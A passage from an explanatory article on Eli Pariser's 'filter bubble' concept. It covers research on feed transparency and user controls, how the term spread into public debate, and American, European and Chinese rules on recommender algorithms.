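In 2011, even basic disclosure would have been an advance. A blogger who had watched the talk complained in The Scholarly Kitchen's *A New Form of Filter Failure* (2011) that nobody was telling users about the algorithms or asking their permission to use them.

Published code can reveal little about what an algorithm does in practice. X released source code for its algorithm in 2023, a few months before Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment. To find out what the algorithm did to political content, they still had to pay volunteers to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each version of the feed. At the start of the study, 784 people ran the extension.

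Publishing the ranking factors or the code would meet Pariser's literal request, which was to see the rules. Only showing users the removed items would fully answer his complaint that they cannot see what the filters leave out. A Facebook user who reads that clicks affect ranking still does not know that the filter hid a particular friend's post about the election yesterday.

Motahhare Eslami's team built a tool that did show what the filter left out. FeedVis, which they used in the 2015 study of 40 Facebook users, compared a person's raw feed with the one Facebook had selected. It worked because friends produce a limited number of posts. A feed that draws on the whole platform leaves out millions, so someone would have to rank the omissions to decide which to display. A company could avoid this by showing the posts ranked just below the cutoff, or the results a stranger would get for the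 same search. A stranger's results would have shown Daniel that the Egyptian protests were missing from his page.

Even good explanations have limits. El Malki and colleagues review research in which transparency overwhelmed users, encouraged misplaced trust or helped people manipulate the system. They also cite other researchers who warn that an explanation can give users a false sense of control if they can't act on it.

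### Handing over the controls

The most common control is a switch between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed, which orders posts by time rather than predicted interest. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the chronological feed with Meta around the 2020 election by moving some Facebook and Instagram users to it for three months. Those users saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. They also spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, according to El Malki and colleagues. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

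The experiment on X complicates the early reading of the 2023 study as evidence that feed algorithms had little political effect. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, the default, so the team could study what happened when people switched in either direction.

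Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

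The accounts people followed help explain the difference. At the end, 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 11.7% of those who moved to the algorithm. People kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so it continued to affect what they saw in the chronological feed. An off switch therefore offers less control than it appears to, especially to someone who finds it after years on the default setting. The comparison is limited because most of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed had chosen to leave the default, and they may have reacted differently from everyone else.

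El Malki and colleagues at Princeton built Bonsai, a system for Bluesky, to give users much more control over their feeds than a switch would. Users describe the feed they want in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules for what to include. Users can edit both and decide how far to favour relevant, recent or popular posts.

In *What happens when social media users take back control?* (Schwarz, 2026), fifteen people tried controlling their social media feeds for an average of 12 days. Some felt liberated because they could like a friend's post without worrying about how the algorithm would use the like. Pariser had similarly objected that Facebook treated his clicks as instructions. But only four people put significant effort into improving their feeds. Five made minimal edits, and the other six were disappointed by their first feeds.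 One participant wanted "to be more in control" but also "to continue to be lazy".

The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends offering controls when people will notice them, such as at sign-up, rather than burying them in the settings. This may help because more people would make a choice, but it would not affect what they chose.

Pariser's requests can conflict here. His Netflix example suggests that people who stop to think will ask for a wider range of content than their clicks imply, but some Bonsai users chose narrower feeds. One wanted trustworthy and neutral sources but added, "I don't want conservative outlets". Another was very happy with a science feed that left politics out. Schwarz's sample request asks for funny dogs and Arsenal football club and rules out anything "distressing or political", which would exclude news about both Egypt and Afghanistan.

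In terms of the formula, these users set *w* to zero or gave the other side's posts a low rating. A platform that follows these choices may build a narrower feed than one based on clicks, but overriding them would take back the control it offered. Fifteen people are too few to show how common such choices are, but Milli and colleagues found a similar risk in ranking by stated preferences. Making the choice explicit at least makes it visible. One Bonsai user, who admitted to already creating an echo chamber in ordinary feeds, said "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules".

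### From better algorithms to public spaces

Pariser moved away from asking companies to adjust their ranking. In 2019 he gave another TED talk, *What obligation do social media platforms have to the greater good?*, and argued for rebuilding platforms on principles from urban planning. He had co-founded Civic Signals with Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin to develop models for this. The same year, The Verge published Zoe Schiffer's interview with him under the title *‘Filter Bubble’ author Eli Pariser on why we need publicly owned social networks*.

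The notes to *Won't You Be My Neighbor?* (2020), a Center for Humane Technology podcast with Pariser, said it was "not enough to expect" the big technology companies to make their tools less harmful. Pariser now co-directs New_ Public, which promotes online equivalents of parks, libraries and town halls. Creating new spaces avoids the question of who at Facebook should set *w*, but raises the questions of who will run them and whether people will use them.

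New_ Public's 2026 report *After the Feed* extends the argument to AI assistants. *WTF is an agentic interface?* (Alderson, 2026) credits the report, an 80-page slide deck, to Pariser and his team. The report describes a chat with an assistant, or a daily briefing from one, as the new intermediary between people and the world (quoted in Ben Werdmuller, *AI may be the new gatekeepers*). Angelica Quicksey, New_ Public's managing director, warned that each person could end up in a "filter bubble of one," with a separate source of information and nothing in common with anyone else (interview with Johnson, *We Don’t Have to Build the Filter Bubble of One*).

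New_ Public's remedy is many small online communities that their members own. Johnson reports that software for a community of 500 people used to cost millions of dollars and now costs a few hundred a month. Finding people to welcome newcomers and settle disputes is harder. These people usually work unpaid, and their burnout is the most common reason such communities collapse.

Most people don't yet use assistants in the way the prediction describes. Public Media Innovators' *Exploration 161* summarises a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, in which about half used chatbots but only 13% got news from them.

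An early trial also gives some reason to doubt that AI must narrow what people read. Lee (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, randomly gave some of 37,561 Washington Post readers AI answers, with links to articles, above their search results. Those readers took in more of the less popular topics and also had more topics in common. But the answers drew on the archive of a single newspaper, whose editors had already decided what was worth publishing. The assistants in *After the Feed* would also draw on a user's inbox, calendar and documents, which would give them far more to personalise with.

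## How the term reached public debate and law

### The first months

TED put the video online in early May 2011, just before the book came out, and the two spread together. On the day the book was published, The Marginalian ran an interview with Pariser below the video and called the talk one of the year's best at TED. Later that month, Pariser made his case in a New York Times opinion piece. According to an undated biography on a documentary film's website, the book became a bestseller and Chris Anderson also ranked the talk among the year's best.

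Pariser's talk asked companies to change, but much of what circulated with the video told users what they could do themselves. When Transcend Media Service, a peace-journalism site, reposted the talk on 6 June, it linked to a TED question-and-answer page with ten ways to turn off the filter bubble. In the Marginalian interview, Pariser advised readers to vary their online routines, explaining that mousetraps work because mice run the same route every day.

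Advice like this suited teachers, whose students could change their habits but not Facebook's ranking. On 23 June 2011, UNAOC listed the talk among its media-literacy materials as "a must see". In April 2013, an instructor at the City University of New York sent it to a class after a discussion, noting that some students might already have seen it (Macaulay ePortfolios, *Filter Bubble Ted Talk*, 2013). A summary appeared on a University of British Columbia site the next year (UBC Blogs, *Filter Bubbles*, 2014). An English course at another New York college still included the talk in spring 2022. One student's response on City Tech OpenLab is mostly about advertisements that keep appearing after people shop, which Pariser had not discussed.

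The biography put the audience at over two million. A copy of TED's page for the talk, made no later than December 2024, shows 5,309,238 views, which fits Pariser's own figure of more than five million. That is a large audience for a talk about ranking software, though TED's most popular talk, Ken Robinson's on schools and creativity, has passed 70 million views. The count does not show how many people watched to the end, watched it for a class, or had already read the book. It also excludes views of copies on other sites and people who learned the phrase from a newspaper.

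### The votes of 2016

The term became much more common after two votes in 2016 whose results surprised many journalists. The day after Britain voted to leave the European Union in June, Tom Steinberg, founder of the civic technology charity mySociety, wrote on Facebook that he was searching the site for people celebrating but could not find any, and he blamed the filter bubble. Katharine Viner, the Guardian's editor, quoted him a few weeks later in *How technology disrupted the truth*, an essay that credited Pariser with the term. In November, ten days after Donald Trump's victory, Wired published *Your Filter Bubble is Destroying Democracy*. Swiss public radio chose "Filterblase", the German translation, as its German-language word of the year for 2016.

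Steinberg's experience has the same weakness as Pariser's screenshots. He may have had few friends who voted to leave, and Facebook's own study had found that friendships narrowed the political news people saw far more than ranking did.

Politicians and technology executives took up the theme, sometimes without using the term. In October 2016 Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, called on internet companies to disclose how their algorithms select information, which she said could distort people's perception. Barack Obama warned in his farewell address in January 2017 that people were retreating into "our own bubbles". A month later Bill Gates told the news site Quartz that social media let people go off with like-minded people, and that this had become a bigger problem than he had expected. Mark Zuckerberg, whose remark about the squirrel had opened the talk, wrote in a public letter that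 February that filter bubbles and fake news were the two most discussed concerns of the past year.

By then many people used "filter bubble" to mean something Pariser had tried to distinguish from it. Gates was describing echo chambers, and the bubbles Obama described included neighbourhoods, college campuses and places of worship as well as social media feeds.

### How much came from the talk

Pariser has a fair claim to have coined the term, and *Search Engine Land* credits him with it in its report on the 2019 Senate bill, *Senate bill seeks to compel tech giants to offer ‘unfiltered’ versions*. The talk's contribution is harder to judge, because he used the phrase before giving it and the book spread alongside the video. A reader who met the term in the summer of 2011 could have got it from the talk, the book or a review.

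The surviving evidence suggests the talk and the book reached somewhat different audiences. Teachers shared the talk, which was free and short. Lawyers writing about the Senate bill pointed to the book, and the legal blog Password Protected (2019) says the bill takes its name from it. A senator's aide may have watched the video first, but nobody has shown that one did.

The elections probably did more than either to make the term common, since the word-of-the-year award came more than five years after the talk. But they do not explain why people chose this phrase when "echo chamber" and "Daily Me" were already available. Pariser supplied a short name that implied software was to blame, and the talk made it easy to pass on. Without him, people would very likely still have worried about online polarisation, though they might have paid more attention to whom users followed and less to what companies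 showed them.

### What the American bill means by "opaque"

The clearest official use of the term is in the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which Senator John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, introduced in 2019 with support from both parties. His office uses the term in its press releases without naming Pariser, and defines it more loosely than he did, as a "potential manipulation zone" that secret algorithms create. By this definition, any personalised feed is a filter bubble, even one that widens what its user sees.

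*Proposed Bill Seeks to Limit the Audacity of Opacity on the Internet*, a note by the law firm Jackson Walker on the House version, quotes the bill's two key definitions. An "opaque algorithm" is a system that determines the order or manner in which users get information "based, in whole or in part, on user-specific data". An "input-transparent" algorithm does not use such data. Data that users deliberately provide to shape their results, such as search terms and saved preferences, do not make an algorithm opaque.

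Both terms therefore describe what goes into the ranking, regardless of whether outsiders can inspect it. The definitions give odd results when applied to some invented feeds.

| How the feed chooses posts | Under the bill |
|---|---|
| By the user's past clicks, using a secret formula | Opaque |
| By the user's past clicks, using a published formula | Opaque |
| By time, from accounts the user follows | Input-transparent |
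| By a secret formula that treats every user alike | Input-transparent |

Adi Robertson (2019) raised this objection in The Verge article *The Senate's secret algorithms bill doesn't actually fight secret algorithms*, arguing that limiting personalisation is not the same as ensuring transparency. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, one of the bill's sponsors, had given the example of someone who searches Google for "pizza delivery" and gets nearby restaurants. Because Google infers the location, the bill would class that search as opaque and require a generic version. If the person typed in the name of their town, the bill would allow Google to use it. Audits have found that location accounts for most of Google's personalisation, so the bill's main effect on search might be to offer people less relevant local results.

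The Filter Bubble Transparency Act would require a platform that uses an opaque algorithm to tell users clearly, when they first encounter it, that it uses their data to choose what they see, and to offer an input-transparent version. According to Tech Policy Press' *Document: Filter Bubble Transparency Act Proposed in House*, the 2021 House text required a prominent icon for switching between the versions wherever the opaque algorithm appeared. Senator John Thune's office, in *Thune, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Internet Platform Transparency* (2021), gave Twitter's switch to a chronological feed as a model. The 2021 bill covered platforms that collect data from more than a million users and take in more than $50 million a year. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, would enforce it and could seek civil penalties for knowing violations.

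The privacy group EPIC supported the aim, but pointed out in *Senators Propose Alternative to Opaque Algorithms* that the bill did not require companies to reveal their algorithms. AGORA's *Kids Online Safety Act, Sec. 13 ("Filter Bubble Transparency")*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, describes a 2023 version that required detailed information about how the algorithm operates and barred platforms from discriminating against people who chose the alternative. This partly addressed EPIC's criticism, but outsiders would still have to trust the company's description of its system.

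### Seven years in Congress

Senator John Thune reintroduced the bill in June 2021, and a House companion followed that November with three co-sponsors from both parties, as ProPublica's *H.R.5921* records. Neither became law. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the measure in July 2023, and the full Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 on 30 July 2024, within a larger package on children's safety and privacy. Thune's office said in *Thune Applauds Senate Passage of His Big Tech Transparency Bill* (2024) that the bill would give users an "algorithm-free option", although sorting posts by time also requires an algorithm. The House did not take up the package before that Congress ended, so the bill would have to be reintroduced.

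Thune's bill has since become part of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which the Commerce Committee approved unanimously on 5 August 2026, as his office announced in *Thune’s Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee* (2026). Hagen (2026) noted in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that senators would still have to settle their differences with the House, which had passed its own bill.

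That bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, passed the House on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, eleven more than the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the bill would require platforms to adopt "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and to offer new parental controls. KOSA would go further and impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to prevent harms including depression and eating disorders. Its Senate supporters say the House bill is too weak without one. Free-speech groups object to both bills because a platform that fears liability may remove lawful speech.

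The House and Senate are divided over issues other than the feed provisions. In November 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's draft *Algorithmic Choice and Transparency Act* (2025) went further than Thune on one point, as it would have made the input-transparent feed the default for the users it covered. Defaults matter because few people change them, as the experiment on X suggested.

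Shortly before the autumn recess, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Thune, as majority leader, could schedule a full debate, but that would take floor time. By mid-November, senators had attached a different online safety measure to the annual defence bill, one that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. If Congress does not pass KOSA before the session ends in early January 2027, Thune's bill will expire with it for a second time.

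Thune's proposal got its best chance of passing when it was added to a children's bill, but this also changed the debate. Congress is now mainly debating addiction, exploitation and mental health, whereas Pariser had worried about adult citizens who did not see the news from Egypt.

### Europe's rules

Europe has gone further than the United States and already has such rules in force. Concern there also started early. In January 2013, an expert group appointed by the European Commission and led by the former Latvian president Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga published *A free and pluralistic media to sustain European democracy*. The report warned, much as Pariser had in his talk, that filtering made people more likely to get only news on subjects that interested them, from a perspective they shared, and that this could harm democracy.

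The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act has two articles on recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what users see. Their ideas resemble those in Pariser's talk, but neither article mentions him or filter bubbles.

Article 27 requires online platforms other than small businesses to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must state which criteria matter most in choosing what a user sees, and the reasons for their relative weight. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, it must let users switch between them at any time from the part of the site where the feed appears.

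Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to provide at least one option for each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to judge things like a person's interests or behaviour. The option could be a chronological feed or a list of the most popular videos in the country.

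Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that these were hard to find and that the apps kept returning users to the profiled version. On 2 October 2025, four weeks before a general election, an Amsterdam court ruled for the group in preliminary proceedings. It ordered Meta to make the option easy for Dutch users to reach and to keep it on once they had chosen it, or pay €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The judge considered resetting a user's choice to be manipulative design, which the Digital Services Act prohibits.

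Meta said it would appeal, and argued that European regulators, not national courts, should decide such questions. The objection has some merit, because courts in 27 countries could reach different conclusions about the same button. But Bits of Freedom got a ruling before an election, while Commission investigations of large platforms often take years.

### The request that lawmakers left out

Set beside Pariser's appeal, the two laws cover similar ground and have the same gap.

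| What Pariser wanted | Filter Bubble Transparency Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| To see the rules | Notice that ranking uses personal data and, in later drafts, how it works | Main criteria and reasons for their weight |
| Control over what gets through | A version using only data the user supplied on purpose | On the largest platforms, an option without profiling |
| To know what the filter removed | No direct duty, though users can compare the two versions | No direct duty, though users can compare the options |
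| A sense of civic responsibility | Nothing | No duty to rank by importance, but the largest platforms must assess risks to civic debate and media pluralism |

The European duty to assess risks comes closest to Pariser's request for civic responsibility. A very large platform that finds its ranking is harming civic debate must take reasonable steps, which can include changing the algorithm. The law does not specify what citizens need to see, so a company could comply without moving a report on Afghanistan up the feed. Germany's 2020 media treaty is more specific about television. It requires the menus of smart TVs and similar devices to make programmes of particular public value easy to find, but it does not cover the order of posts in a social media feed.

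American lawmakers would have trouble going even that far. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects a platform's selection and arrangement of posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere to impose its own idea of ideological balance. The majority expressly left open whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. A company that took Pariser's advice and edited for civic value might therefore have stronger protection from regulation than one that chose posts by clicks alone.

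China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, give users a way to turn personalised recommendations off, much as Pariser wanted. They also let the state decide what is important for citizens to see, by requiring services to promote "mainstream values" and to put approved kinds of content in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending searches.
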